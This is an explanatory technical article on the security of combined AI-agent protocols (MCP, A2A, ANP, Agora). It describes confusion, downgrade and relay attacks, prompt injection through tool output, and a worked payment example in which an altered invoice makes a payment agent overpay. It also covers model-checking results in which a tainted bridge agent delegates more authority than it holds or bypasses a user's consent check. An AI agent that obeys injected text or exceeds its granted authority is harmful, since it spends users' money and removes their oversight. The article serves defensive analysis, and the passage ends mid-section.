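# Confusion, downgrade and relay attacks when AI-agent communication protocols are combined

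## The agent protocols and what each takes on trust

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling a tool or passing a task to another program. Agents from different companies need a common way to reach data and each other, so developers have published several communication protocols since 2024. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an AI application call tools and read data that servers offer. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent find another, delegate a task to it and receive the result. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) serves agents on open networks, where the parties may never have dealt with each other. Agora lets agents work out how to communicate as they go, by exchanging written protocol documents. Each protocol has its own trust assumptions, meaning things it relies on without checking, and a system that uses two protocols takes on both sets.

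Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant whether a supplier's invoice is ready for payment. The assistant looks up the invoice in the company's database over MCP, then asks another firm's agent over A2A to review the supplier for compliance problems. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes production systems as typically using MCP for internal databases and local tools, and A2A for subtasks that separate organisations carry out, such as billing or compliance review. The assistant is a bridge, a component that receives messages under one protocol and acts or sends messages under another.

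### Reading data over MCP

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Before MCP, as Lotfi and colleagues explain, every pairing of a model with a tool needed its own connector, so N models and M tools required N × M connectors. A shared interface cuts that to N + M. The MCP project names its versions by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. On the day of that release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP development kits at more than 400 million a month.

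In the invoice example, the assistant runs an MCP client, which connects to an MCP server in front of the database. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns their names and descriptions. The language model reads the descriptions and picks a tool that looks up invoices. The client sends the call, and the result is added to the model's input.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so the server might not require a login first. A server on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from the local environment. For servers that clients reach over the web, the rules come from OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act on a user's account without learning the user's password. OAuth's login service, called the authorization server, asks the user for consent and issues the client an access token, which is a string of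 characters. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it before answering. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A token's scope limits what the holder may do, such as reading files but not writing them, and its audience is the service that should accept it.

For the invoice lookup, the exchange goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that identifies the authorization server.
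2. The client fetches the authorization server's details, writes down which issuer it expects to hear from, and opens a browser page where the employee approves the access.
3. The browser returns with a code. If the response names its issuer, the client compares that name with the one it wrote down.
4. The client trades the code for a token. A secret that it generated at the start shows that it is the same program that began the exchange.
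5. The client repeats its original request, this time with the token.

In steps 2 and 4, the client must also state which MCP server the token is for. Specifications of this kind use MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a strong recommendation and MAY for an option. The rules on a token's audience, its intended recipient, are MUSTs. An MCP server that uses this login must verify that each token was meant for it, and must not accept other tokens or pass them along. These rules create a binding, or verifiable link, between the token and its intended recipient.

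The rules for names are weaker. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July revision, recommends (SHOULD) but does not require that clients and servers identify themselves in each message, and each side supplies its own name. The list also adds no signature for tool descriptions. A client can therefore know for certain that its token belongs with the server at a given address, but it has only the server operator's description of what the tools there do.

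The July revision also removed the handshake in which client and server agreed on a version. Under the new rules in Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), every request carries a version date. A server that does not support that version returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client picks one and tries again. Some clients can also fall back to the old handshake for older servers, which is the kind of option that downgrade attacks exploit.

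### Delegating a task over A2A

Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and handed its governance to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, according to the vendor Waxell. The Linux Foundation calls that version the first stable specification and counted more than 150 organisations supporting the protocol in its first year. Neither that count nor MCP's download figures show how many systems run the two protocols together.

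Older material also uses the abbreviation ACP, which has stood for several protocols. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol did much the same job as A2A and merged into it in August 2025, though surveys from earlier that year list it separately. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, is unrelated. So is the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe created for purchases through an agent.

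To hand over the compliance review, the assistant first fetches the other agent's Agent Card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines this as a document in which an agent states its identity, skills, address and accepted login methods. The assistant obtains a suitable credential outside A2A, then sends it with a message. The remote server must authenticate every request. It can answer at once, or it can open a task with an identifier and a status that the assistant follows until the result arrives. The remote agent may pause the task to ask for more information, or because it needs authorization itself and leaves the assistant to arrange it.

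An A2A card can require clients to log in with an API key (a fixed secret string), ordinary web authentication, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login layer on top of OAuth) or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. TLS is the encryption behind secure web pages, and a certificate ties a server to its domain name. The specification requires encryption in production and recommends that clients check the server's certificate. Whoever runs the server decides what an authenticated client may do.

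None of this shows whether the other agent is good at compliance reviews or honest about them, so the assistant has to judge that from the card alone. Version 1.0 lets publishers sign their cards. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor article, says that signing is optional and that clients should verify a signature when there is one. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signer puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and signs the result. The verifier then looks up the signer's public key in a key set that the signature points to. Anyone can publish a key set, so a valid signature is worth little until the client has decided whose signatures to accept. The vendor article rightly treats that decision as a separate policy for the operator to write. Even a card from a recognised signer may exaggerate, and Lotfi and colleagues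 found no mechanism in A2A for verifying the skills a card advertises.

They also describe A2A authentication as strictly hop-by-hop, meaning each connection establishes only who is at its other end. If the compliance agent passes part of the review to a third agent, that agent can authenticate the compliance agent but has no standard way to confirm that the work began with the employee's request.

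Lotfi and colleagues see control as the decisive difference between MCP and A2A. They describe MCP servers as tools controlled by the host application, and A2A agents as independent peers whose inner workings are hidden by design. This description fits an MCP server on the employee's own laptop. It fits less well when another company runs the server, because that company can hide as much as any A2A agent can. Much of MCP's login system exists for servers run by another company.

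### ANP and Agora

ANP replaces the login service with decentralized identifiers (DIDs). A DID is a string that leads to a document containing public keys. The owner signs messages with the matching private key, and anyone can check the signature against the document without asking a central authority. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares all four protocols and describes ANP as three layers: one for identity and encryption, one for negotiation, and one in which agents find each other and do the work. Under ANP the assistant would search a discovery service for compliance agents, read the candidates' description files, and send its choice a request that proves the assistant's identity. ANP is designed to be combined with other protocols, so its negotiation layer lets the two agents choose which protocol to use for the job,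 and Agora is one of the options.

A DID shows that the same key holder is present each time, but not that the key holder is competent or is the company a searcher had in mind. Anbiaee and colleagues call ANP the only one of the four protocols that guarantees identity cryptographically, yet they also warn that malicious agents could pose as reputable ones in its open discovery, where agents declare their own capabilities. Both statements can be true because searches return descriptions, and two agents can have nearly the same description even though they cannot share an identifier.

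Agora, a design from 2024, lets language models negotiate how agents will communicate, because a method that handles every kind of message tends to be expensive to run or laborious to set up. The assistant and the compliance agent would agree on a protocol document that might specify which invoice fields to send and the form of the verdict. Other agents can reuse the document later, even if they have never dealt with the agents that wrote it. Agents name themselves, and proof of identity is optional. Anbiaee and colleagues note that the design assumes cooperative parties and has no explicit threat model.

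One team found no earlier security analysis of ANP or Agora, so most of what follows about these two protocols rests on that team's reading of the designs. Claims about MCP and A2A can be checked against current specifications.

### The four compared

In the table, the MCP column follows the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, and the A2A column follows version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol. The exception is the remark on unsigned tool descriptions, which comes from Anbiaee and colleagues, as do the ANP and Agora columns.

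| | MCP | A2A | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for identity | The authorization server vouches for the token; tools and servers name themselves | The domain certificate vouches for the address; the Agent Card is the agent's own statement | The holder of the DID's private key | The agent itself |
| How login works | Optional; OAuth for web servers, local credentials otherwise | Any method the card lists, from API keys to OAuth and mutual TLS | Proof of control over the DID | No proof of identity required |
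| What is signed | No mandatory signature on tool descriptions | The Agent Card, if the publisher chooses | Core documents; software further down the chain can escape the check | No end-to-end signature on protocol documents |
| Who checks messages | The server checks that the token is meant for it | The server authenticates each request and validates its format | The receiving agent checks identity; the negotiation layer checks what agents agree | The agents, with no mandatory integrity check |
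| How versions are chosen | A date on every request; after an error, the client picks from the server's list | A version header on every request; a missing or empty one means 0.3 | Version hints, with optional enforcement | Agents settle on a document and may accept an old one |

A second Agentic AI Foundation guide warns developers that a missing A2A version header means version 0.3. The rule is easy to misread because a missing header looks as if it should mean the latest version.

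The row on message checks lists tests of tokens, identities and formats. Each protocol leaves it to the agents, or to the people who deploy them, to decide whether a well-formed message from an authenticated sender is true and whether the sender was entitled to make the request.

How much that matters depends on the attacker. Security analysts traditionally use the Dolev–Yao model, named after the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, in which the attacker can read, block, copy, alter and inject any message on the network but cannot break encryption or forge signatures. An encrypted connection with a properly checked certificate prevents most of what such an attacker could do on a single link, but it does not protect against someone who is entitled to be at the other end. Lotfi and colleagues assume that kind of attacker, an authenticated client, server or go-between who sends only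 messages that A2A permits. In their one experiment, Anbiaee and colleagues allow the attacker to offer an MCP server alongside the genuine ones but not to intercept traffic. A result against one of these attackers does not automatically hold against the others.

### Twelve weaknesses, rated by judgment

Anbiaee and colleagues went on to rate each protocol for twelve weaknesses, four at each of three stages in its life:

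- Creation and configuration: weak identity checks, registration files that anyone can alter, names that can collide, and no baseline security policy.
- Operation: no binding between a component and its provider, loose control over shared data, excessive privileges, and no limits on the rate of requests.
- Update and maintenance: credentials that outlive an update, no protection against a return to older versions, unverified updates, and uncontrolled changes in the software on which a component depends.

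Their method adapts a risk-assessment guide from NIST, the US standards agency. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two. A product of 1 or 2 is low risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. A weakness that is easy to exploit but does little harm (3 × 1) is therefore medium risk, and one that is hard to exploit and does moderate harm (1 × 2) is low risk.

The scores are expert judgments about each protocol's design and don't measure how often it has been attacked. Because there were few public deployments to study, the team looked at whether each protocol requires a given safeguard, makes it optional or omits it, and at how far the damage could spread.

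At the creation stage, the team rated ANP low to medium risk and A2A in the middle, with MCP and Agora at higher risk because almost anyone can enrol a component. The team again rated MCP and Agora high risk in operation, because MCP does not enforce the integrity of the code that runs and Agora's agents negotiate their protocol documents at runtime. For updates, all four protocols ranged from medium to high risk. No protocol had adequate protection at every stage.

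The A2A ratings need some care because the paper treats A2A as a protocol that authenticates with OAuth and signed tokens. According to its reference list, the team consulted A2A's own documents in August 2025, seven months before version 1.0. For seven of the twelve weaknesses, the paper expects limited damage because OAuth or its narrowly scoped tokens would contain the attacker. But the specification allows OAuth without requiring it. An agent whose card asks only for an API key complies with A2A and lacks that protection, so its risk could be much higher than the published rating. The paper overstates the risk on card signatures, because it describes Agent Cards as unsigned and publishers can now sign them.

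A larger limitation is that the method rates each protocol by itself and produces no score for a combination such as MCP and A2A. A low rating for ANP's identity checks, for example, is of little use in judging a system in which an ANP agent passes its requests to an MCP server that has no login.

### Confusion, downgrade and relay

Anbiaee and colleagues discuss combining the four protocols in the last section of their paper, on future research. They argue that it creates an opening for confusion, downgrade and relay abuse, because the protocols rest on different trust assumptions and use different methods of authentication and validation. Their analysis documents these differences, but the attacks are a prediction. The team did not test across protocols, and its experiment, on servers that offer tools with the same name, used only MCP.

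A confusion attack misleads a party about who sent a message or what kind of message it is. A downgrade attack makes parties use weaker protection than they could have. A relay attack forwards a genuine message or credential to a party or context it was not meant for.

A guard at the door of an office building could face all three attacks. In a confusion attack, a thief wears a courier's jacket and the guard lets the thief in as the courier. In a downgrade attack, the thief persuades the guard that the badge reader is broken, so the guard uses a paper sign-in sheet instead. In a relay attack, the thief borrows a real visitor's pass from the building next door and the guard accepts it. Checking only for forgery would not catch this, because the pass is genuine.

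In the invoice example, confusion would occur if the assistant mistook a sentence in a database record for an instruction from the employee. A downgrade would occur if someone hid the OAuth option from the assistant, so that it logged in to the compliance agent with an API key instead. If the assistant passed the token for the invoice database to the compliance agent along with the task, whoever ran that agent could try to relay it back to the database. MCP's audience check would not stop them, because the token is valid for that database.

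## Why protocols that are safe alone can fail together

The relayed token exposes the invoices even though nobody has forged a credential or broken any encryption. MCP's audience check is useful only while the approved client is the sole holder of the token, and that stopped being true when the assistant sent the token over A2A.

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the prediction by Anbiaee and colleagues takes four steps:

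1. A protocol's guarantees hold only while its assumptions hold.
2. A bridge turns the output of one protocol into the input of another.
3. That output may not satisfy the second protocol's assumptions.
4. The second protocol's guarantees can therefore fail although nobody has broken either protocol.

Even early login protocols could lose their security guarantees when their assumptions no longer held. *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, 2002) describes one that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder designed for people who would contact only those they trusted. Gavin Lowe later found an attack that works without that assumption. Suppose Alice and Bob both follow the protocol, but Alice opens a conversation with Ivan, who is dishonest. Ivan passes her opening message on to Bob under her name. Bob answers with a challenge that only Alice can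 decrypt, and Ivan forwards it to her. She decrypts it for Ivan, believing it came from him, and Ivan uses her answer to convince Bob that he is Alice.

A receiver that checks more for itself can rely on fewer assumptions. For example, a payment server that verifies the customer's own signature on the amount doesn't need to trust the agents that passed the order along.

Only some systems pass one protocol's output to another. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) models a bridge between protocols as a set of actions that carry information from one to the other, such as using an MCP tool's output as the input of an A2A task. If a company uses MCP in its accounts department and A2A in its warehouse, and the two deployments share no agents, data or keys, it faces the risks of each protocol but none from combining them.

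The argument also requires that the output violate an assumption of the next protocol. The conclusion doesn't follow if the bridge checks those assumptions first, or if the output carries proof that the recipient can verify. In the token case, the assistant could prevent the failure by keeping credentials out of its A2A messages. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that a failure is possible, not how often it happens.

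### Two protocols and one key

Cryptographers encountered this problem in the 1990s in protocols that shared keys. *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) describes an attacker who designs a new protocol that uses the same keys as an existing one. The new protocol can be very strong by itself, but the attacker builds it so that its messages help break the existing one.

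Canetti and colleagues state the general result that for any cryptographic protocol, someone can construct another that interacts with it insecurely, as long as the two share some secret. They add that protocols built for this purpose are not always realistic, although Kelsey and his colleagues came up with many that were. In an April 1997 mailing-list message, quoted in a reply by Keromytis (1997), Kelsey wrote that he had struggled to find an accidental case and that people at the workshop had then told him of several.

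Cortier and Delaune (2008), in *Safely composing security protocols*, give about the smallest example possible:

- **Protocol 1.** Alice encrypts a secret with Bob's public key and sends it to him.
- **Protocol 2.** Alice encrypts a fresh random number with Bob's public key and sends it to him. Bob decrypts it and sends the number back unencrypted, which shows that he is there.

Protocol 1 keeps Alice's secret safe as long as Bob runs no other protocol. If he also runs protocol 2 with the same key, an attacker can combine a confusion attack with a relay attack by copying Alice's encrypted secret and sending it to Bob as though it were the first message of protocol 2. Bob then decrypts the secret and sends it back unencrypted.

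To prevent this, Alice adds a tag to each message before encrypting it. She puts a 1 next to the secret and a 2 next to the random number. Bob, running protocol 2, decrypts the copied message, finds a 1 where he expects a 2, and stops. The attacker can't change the tag without knowing the rest of the message, because both are encrypted together.

Protocol designers already recommended tags of this kind. Cortier and Delaune proved that they are sufficient under certain conditions. Write Π₁ for a protocol with a proven security property φ, and Π₂ for any other protocol. The property survives when the two run side by side (if Π₁ ⊨ φ, then Π₁ | Π₂ ⊨ φ) provided that:

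- no encrypted, signed or hashed part of a message in Π₁ can match such a part in Π₂, whatever values the parties fill in;
- neither protocol sends long-term secret keys as message content, even under encryption;
- parties send as readable content only values that they generated or received as readable content;
- φ concerns Π₁ and not the encrypted messages of Π₂.

Tags address only the first condition. Suppose one protocol sends a tagged secret encrypted under a key that Alice and Bob share, and another sends that same key unencrypted. The second protocol has no encrypted messages that could be confused with those of the first, but anyone who sees the key can still read the secret.

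Both protocols need tags, too. Cortier and Delaune suggest that SSL, the forerunner of today's web encryption, should have included the text "ssl2.0" in every encrypted message, and they promise safety only alongside other protocols that also tag their encrypted messages. Their theorem covers secrecy and several forms of authentication, but not the kind that requires counting, so it does not guarantee that Bob acts only once on each order from Alice. *Protocol composition for arbitrary primitives* (Ciobâcă and Cortier, 2010) later extended the approach to cases where one protocol sets up a key and another uses it.

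The theorem leaves a bigger gap for agents because it assumes that each participant's role belongs to only one protocol, and that combining the protocols means putting both sets of roles in the same environment. The assistant in the invoice example has a role in both protocols, since it reads over MCP and writes over A2A. Tags would help if an MCP server and an A2A agent accepted messages signed with the same key, but they give no assurance about what the assistant carries from one protocol to the other. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) makes much the same distinction between the older results on cryptography and bridges that pass on meaning.

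### DROWN and ALPACA

Both of the following attacks cross a protocol boundary in widely used software, though neither involves an agent protocol.

SSLv2 dates from 1995, and researchers broke it almost immediately. Many operators still left it enabled, especially for email. According to Aviram and colleagues, the common view at the time was that SSLv2 was at least better than no encryption. Up-to-date browsers never used it, so it seemed harmless on a server that also offered TLS, its modern successor.

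*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can read a recorded TLS session by using a server that accepts SSLv2 and holds the same private key. In one common way of opening a TLS connection, the browser encrypts a secret with the server's public key. The attacker records about 1,000 of these openings, alters them so that they might pass for SSLv2 messages, and sends them to the SSLv2 server. That server decrypts whatever it receives and replies before the other side has shown that it knows the secret. SSLv2 also allowed very short keys because of US export rules, so the attacker can try every possible key against the reply and learn part of what the server decrypted. After about 40,000 connections and 2⁵⁰ steps of computation, the attacker can read one of the recorded TLS sessions. The team did this in under eight hours for $440 of rented computing.

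The SSLv2 server plays Bob's role here by decrypting messages that belong to another protocol. It can run on a different machine from the HTTPS server under attack. The team found that 17% of HTTPS servers supported SSLv2 but 33% were vulnerable, because many shared a key with another service, such as a mail server, that still accepted SSLv2.

DROWN is an imperfect example of safe protocols failing together, since SSLv2 was never safe. But it shows that a protocol can lose its guarantee because of another protocol that its users don't use. The main fix was to remove the weak protocol. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, made the vulnerable configuration impossible, and Microsoft had already disabled SSLv2 in its web server. By 2019 the share of HTTPS servers still exposed had fallen to an estimated 1.2%. The internet standard *Recommendations for Secure Use of Transport Layer Security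 (TLS)* (Sheffer, Saint-Andre and Fossati, 2022) forbids software to negotiate SSLv2.

TLS protects web pages, email and file transfers alike, and a certificate identifies a host without specifying which of those services is meant. *ALPACA* (Brinkmann, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker on the network path can exploit this without breaking the encryption. Suppose a company uses one certificate for all its subdomains, including a website and a file server. The attacker redirects a browser's connection from the website to the file server. The certificate is valid for both, so the browser sends its request, along with the cookie that keeps the user logged in. A file server that tolerates commands it doesn't recognise may store the request where the attacker can collect it. In other versions of the attack, the browser runs the attacker's code as if it came from the website.

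The team counted 1.4 million web servers whose traffic an attacker could redirect in this way. For 114,000 of them, it also found a mail or file server that would make the redirection useful to the attacker. Most versions of the attack require control of the network path, which is hard to get on the open internet and easier on a local network.

Here the fix resembles Cortier and Delaune's tag. While the TLS connection is being set up, an extension called ALPN lets the client name the protocol it wants, and another, SNI, lets it name the host. A server that requires a match closes the connection before any application data is sent. Many servers did not require one, and some did not support ALPN at all. After the disclosure, maintainers of TLS libraries made strict checking easier to implement, browser makers blocked more ports, and Sheffer and colleagues tightened the standard for SNI. APNIC's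 *ALPACA attack* (2021) notes the limits of two other remedies: separate certificates for every service are not always practical, and checks inside each application stop only known attacks.

The repair is incomplete because two services on the same host can still be confused if they use the same protocol on different ports, as the researchers warn on their website, *ALPACA Attack*. MCP servers on the web and A2A agents both commonly use HTTP, so ALPN does not distinguish them. If a company runs both on one host, a check above TLS has to separate them, such as a token whose only audience is the MCP server. The ALPACA team tested browsers against mail and file servers, so it is unknown whether anyone could exploit an agent system this way.

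### A payment of up to 200 euros

Suppose the employee tells the assistant to pay a printing firm's latest invoice, up to 200 euros. The assistant reads the invoice from the company's database over MCP. It delegates the payment over A2A to another company's payment agent. That agent calls its own payment tool over MCP, and the tool takes an amount and an account number.

The genuine invoice is for 180 euros. Someone with access to the database changes the amount to 1,800 and replaces the account number. The payment then goes as follows:

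1. The assistant requests the invoice with a valid token. The server checks the token's audience and returns the altered record.
2. The assistant sends the payment agent the invoice, with a note that the employee has approved it. The note leaves out the limit. The payment agent authenticates the assistant and accepts the task.
3. The payment agent reads the amount and the account number off the invoice and calls the tool, with a token that is meant for the payment server. The server checks the token and pays 1,800 euros to the wrong account.

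The payment agent has become a confused deputy because it has used its authority to make payments for someone who lacks that authority. The altered record contains only a false amount and a false account number, with no instruction to any model. The limit could also be lost without an attacker. If the printer had honestly billed 230 euros, the same messages would have led to a payment that the employee never approved.

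A bridge that rewrites a message for another protocol can drop a fact or keep it only as text that the next party cannot verify. The table shows what happens to five facts across the three exchanges, assuming that each party does exactly what the protocols require.

| | Invoice lookup (MCP) | Delegation (A2A) | Payment call (MCP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's identity | The invoice server can link the token to the employee, if it requires login | The payment agent authenticates the assistant; the employee is at most a name in the text | The payment server authenticates the payment agent only |
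| 200-euro limit | The assistant has it; the server doesn't need it | Survives only if the assistant writes it down | Lost, since the tool has no field for it |
| Approval | The assistant has it | The payment agent has the assistant's word for it | The server treats the call itself as approval |
| Intended recipient | The employee named the firm; the account number comes from the invoice | Both travel as text, with nothing to tie them together | Only the account number remains |
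| Invoice's origin | The assistant knows which server sent the record, but not who last edited it | The payment agent knows only that the assistant sent it | Lost |

MCP's audience check and A2A's authentication of each request both worked in the example, but the specifications require very little of what the employee cares about. Zheng and Zhang, who studied earlier versions of both protocols, found that A2A specified neither the scope of a delegation nor any need for the user's consent, and that MCP recommended consent without requiring it. The gap in A2A is consistent with the hop-by-hop authentication that Lotfi and colleagues described.

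A careful implementer could have ordinary software in the company sign a short statement when the employee clicks "approve". The statement would identify the employee, the firm to be paid, its account number, the limit, an expiry date and a serial number. The account number should come from the company's own supplier records, because the invoice is the document in doubt. The payment server would verify the signature, compare the statement with the call, and reject any serial number that had already been used. Anything the two agents dropped or garbled on the way would then matter much less. A cruder measure is to pay from an account that holds only 200 euros, which enforces the limit but doesn't control who receives the money.

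The signed statement works only if the payment company agrees to read it, knows whose signatures to accept and has a place for it in its tool, so the two companies have to arrange this together.

The payment example also requires a change to the fourth step of the argument. DROWN broke TLS's guarantee that a session stays private. In the payment example, MCP and A2A met all their guarantees. The employee expected the whole system to preserve the 200-euro limit, but neither protocol guaranteed that. Such failures are harder to find by examining one protocol at a time, because neither protocol's rules are broken.

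### When the bridge is a language model

A conventional bridge copies known fields from one format to another, so its developer can list which fields cross and which don't, and a test that passes once will keep passing. When the bridge is an agent, a language model reads the incoming message as text and writes the outgoing one. It might include a limit such as "up to 200 euros" in one task, then omit it or change it to "about 200 euros" in the next. The outgoing message is valid A2A in each case.

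Tags also protect much less when a model reads them. Bob's program rejects a wrong tag because it compares two values before doing anything else. A model receives the employee's request, the invoice and the payment agent's replies as one run of text. Software can label each part, but the model processes the labels as more text to interpret, and nothing forces it to stop at a mismatch. Whoever writes an invoice can also include a fake label. Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in a tool's output as though the user had written them, is possible for the same reason.

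Cortier and Delaune's proof would not apply to an AI model even if the tags were perfect, because it describes each participant as a fixed sequence of messages to send and receive. An AI model's next message may instead depend on anything it has read under either protocol.

Unlike a simple converter, a model that still has the limit in its context may detect that 1,800 is more than 200 and go back to the employee, even if no developer wrote a rule for that case. This is useful, but less reliable than the comparison of tags that Bob uses. A check is dependable when it runs in ordinary code outside the model, which can hold back the payment whatever the model outputs.

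### Is this just poor integration?

A sceptic could blame all these failures on careless work rather than on the protocols, since the assistant should have passed on the limit and the operators should have used separate keys.

This is largely right for a system with one owner. A company that runs the assistant, the payment agent and the payment server can pass the signed approval through all three, and is at fault if it doesn't. But A2A exists so that agents from different organisations can work together. Even if the employer's developers write "200 euros" into every task they send, they can't make another company's payment server enforce that limit.

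Skilled designers have also missed such interactions inside a single protocol. Canetti and colleagues describe an attack on a very early version of SSL, which had one procedure for opening a session and another for resuming it. Either procedure could require the client to sign a challenge, and the signature did not record which procedure it was for or how strong the encryption was. An attacker who had cracked the key of a weakly encrypted session could wait for the client to resume it, open a new, strongly encrypted session in the client's name with the same key, and forward the server's challenge to the client. The client would sign the challenge as part of resuming the old session, and the attacker would gain whatever privileges came with strong encryption. The attack combines confusion, weak protection and relay, and separate analyses of the two procedures would not have found it. Later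 versions fixed the problem by having the parties sign a digest of all the earlier messages in the exchange, which ties each signature to its context.

The operators in the DROWN case followed what was considered sensible advice and were not unusually careless, yet a third of HTTPS servers were exposed. The ALPACA paper calls the flaw it describes "an emergent property of the TLS landscape", with no single browser or server at fault.

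Canetti and colleagues describe a trade-off between constraining a protocol and constraining the environment in which it runs. Blaming every failure on poor integration places all the constraints on the environment. That may be reasonable for one well-understood pair of protocols, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of protocols (four protocols make 6 pairs, and ten make 45). Each pair may need its own decision about what a bridge must preserve. If the protocols had a standard way to carry a limit or an approval, developers would still have to use it correctly, but they would not have to design a new one for each pair.

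## What formal models of bridged protocols have found

The payment example covered one sequence of messages, worked through by hand. A model checker is a program that checks every sequence a set of rules allows, up to a fixed size, and reports any that reaches a forbidden state. Three studies from 2026 applied model checkers or similar tools to bridges between agent protocols. The same two researchers led two of them.

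### How a checker finds a counterexample

An analyst first describes the system's state, such as which agent holds which permissions, and the actions that can change it. The analyst then writes an invariant, a statement that should be true in every state. A common invariant for delegation is that a delegate never gains more authority than the delegator had. For any delegation D:

granted(D) ⊆ held(delegator of D)

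In words, every permission that D passes on must be one that the delegator holds.

Suppose there are two permissions, to read invoices and to pay them, and three agents: the assistant, the compliance agent and an archive agent. The assistant starts with both permissions. Any agent that has been given a task can delegate to any other, and no rule limits what it passes on. The checker tries every possible action from the starting state, then every action from each state that results, and soon finds this:

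| Step | Action | Assistant holds | Compliance agent holds | Archive agent holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | read, pay | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | The assistant delegates "read" to the compliance agent | read, pay | read | nothing |
| 2 | The compliance agent delegates "pay" to the archive agent | read, pay | read | pay |

Step 2 breaks the invariant because the compliance agent passed on a permission it never had. The sequence is a counterexample that anyone can confirm by following the steps. If the analyst adds a rule that agents can delegate only permissions they hold, the checker finds no counterexamples.

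Two permissions can be distributed among three agents in only 64 ways, but five permissions can be distributed among ten agents in about 10¹⁵ ways, so analysts keep their models small. A counterexample found in a small model follows from the rules. Finding no counterexample is weaker evidence, because a larger system might fail in a way that the small one can't.

In the model, the archive agent can pay as soon as the table lists "pay" beside its name. A real payment server would still require a token. The counterexample therefore proves that the protocol lacks a rule, but not that a real payment would go through.

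### From specification clauses to 20 failures

In AgentRFC, published in March 2026, Zheng and Zhang built their models from the protocols' own documents. They extracted every clause that affects behaviour, safety or authority and labelled it MUST, SHOULD, MAY or unspecified. For MCP, they extracted 37 clauses from eight documents. Their software then translated the clauses into TLA+, a language for describing systems that change step by step, and ran TLC, the model checker for TLA+.

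The models separate actions the protocol permits, events nobody intends (such as a token expiring) and actions an attacker takes. This lets a sceptical reader ask whether the damaging step in any counterexample came from the specification or was added by the analysts.

The invariants come from eleven security principles, which cover areas such as credential lifetime, user consent and the completeness of audit records. Zheng and Zhang label each one according to whether the specification requires it, the specification recommends it, or they added it themselves. Software that fails a required property breaks the protocol's rules. Failing an added property breaks no rule, but it means that the protocol could be safer.

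To model a combination, they joined two protocol models through a shared bridge. The bridge tracks whether a flaw on one side has tainted it, whether it has forwarded credentials, and whether its operations appear in an audit record. Of the 21 invariants across five such models, 20 failed. The remaining one, which concerned isolation between groups of delegating agents, held because of how they had built the model.

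Two of the five models join a protocol to itself, one as a chain of tool servers and the other as a federation of delegating agents. The other three join different protocols. One of these connects a tool protocol such as MCP to a delegation protocol such as A2A. The remaining two involve what Zheng and Zhang call a capability protocol, which in their later work is the Agent Communication Protocol. That protocol had merged into A2A seven months before AgentRFC appeared, so the MCP–A2A model is the most relevant to current systems.

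### Three paths through a bridge

In the MCP–A2A model, the failure is a cascade:

1. An MCP tool returns text that an attacker wrote, and nothing removes the instructions in it.
2. The bridge takes in the text and becomes tainted.
3. The tainted bridge delegates a task over A2A, and the recipient ends up with more authority than its original grant.
4. No audit record covers the whole path, because the bridge lies outside the records of both protocols.

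The chain of tool servers, in which a client connects to server A and A passes some calls on to server B, failed all five of its invariants. Text injected at B travels back through A, and the client has no way to check B. Zheng and Zhang consider this the riskiest pattern, partly because they believe it is the most widely deployed. Both links use the same protocol, so the chain does not cross a protocol boundary. One of its failures, forwarding credentials, would also breach MCP's current ban on passing tokens along, so it does not exploit a gap in the protocol.

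In the third path, a request avoids the user's consent check by going through a different protocol. Suppose the employee's application asks for confirmation before any MCP tool deletes a supplier record, but the assistant can also reach an agent that deletes records on request, under a protocol with no consent step. If the assistant sends the job to that agent, the agent deletes the record without anyone asking the employee. Zheng and Zhang describe the bridge in this case as a confused deputy.

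This result does cross a protocol boundary, but it holds only if both routes lead to the same operation and the confirmation is part of the route rather than the operation. If the database required proof of approval before deleting anything, the detour would not avoid the check. MCP only recommends consent, so the model shows the loss of a protection that the application had added, not one that MCP guaranteed.

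### How much the 20 failures prove

Zheng and Zhang emphasise that examining the protocols individually could not have revealed any of the 20 failures. This is nearly true by definition, because the invariants refer to the bridge, and a model of MCP alone does not include one.

They also designed the bridge themselves rather than taking it from a product, and it can taint a delegation because they gave it an action that does so. A bridge that compared every outgoing delegation with the original grant would not produce the cascade. The finding is best read as a list of mistakes that a developer could make without breaking either protocol's rules. It is little evidence of how many developers have made them.

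The models are small, with two or three agents and two capabilities, though this matters less for counterexamples than it would if no failures had been found. A bigger difficulty is that Zheng and Zhang withheld the full traces until software maintainers had time to respond. Without a trace, an outsider cannot tell whether a failure requires an attacker or which clause would prevent it.

Zheng and Zhang's choice of sources also raises doubts. They cite the first version of MCP, from November 2024. They expand ANP as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and credit a white paper by an ANP working group, but the protocol's own project and Anbiaee and colleagues call it the Agent Network Protocol. Zheng and Zhang may have got the name wrong or modelled a different document, so their remarks on ANP need caution. None of the five pairings, as they describe them, includes ANP, and the 20 failures don't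 depend on which explanation is right.

### Replaying the failures on real software

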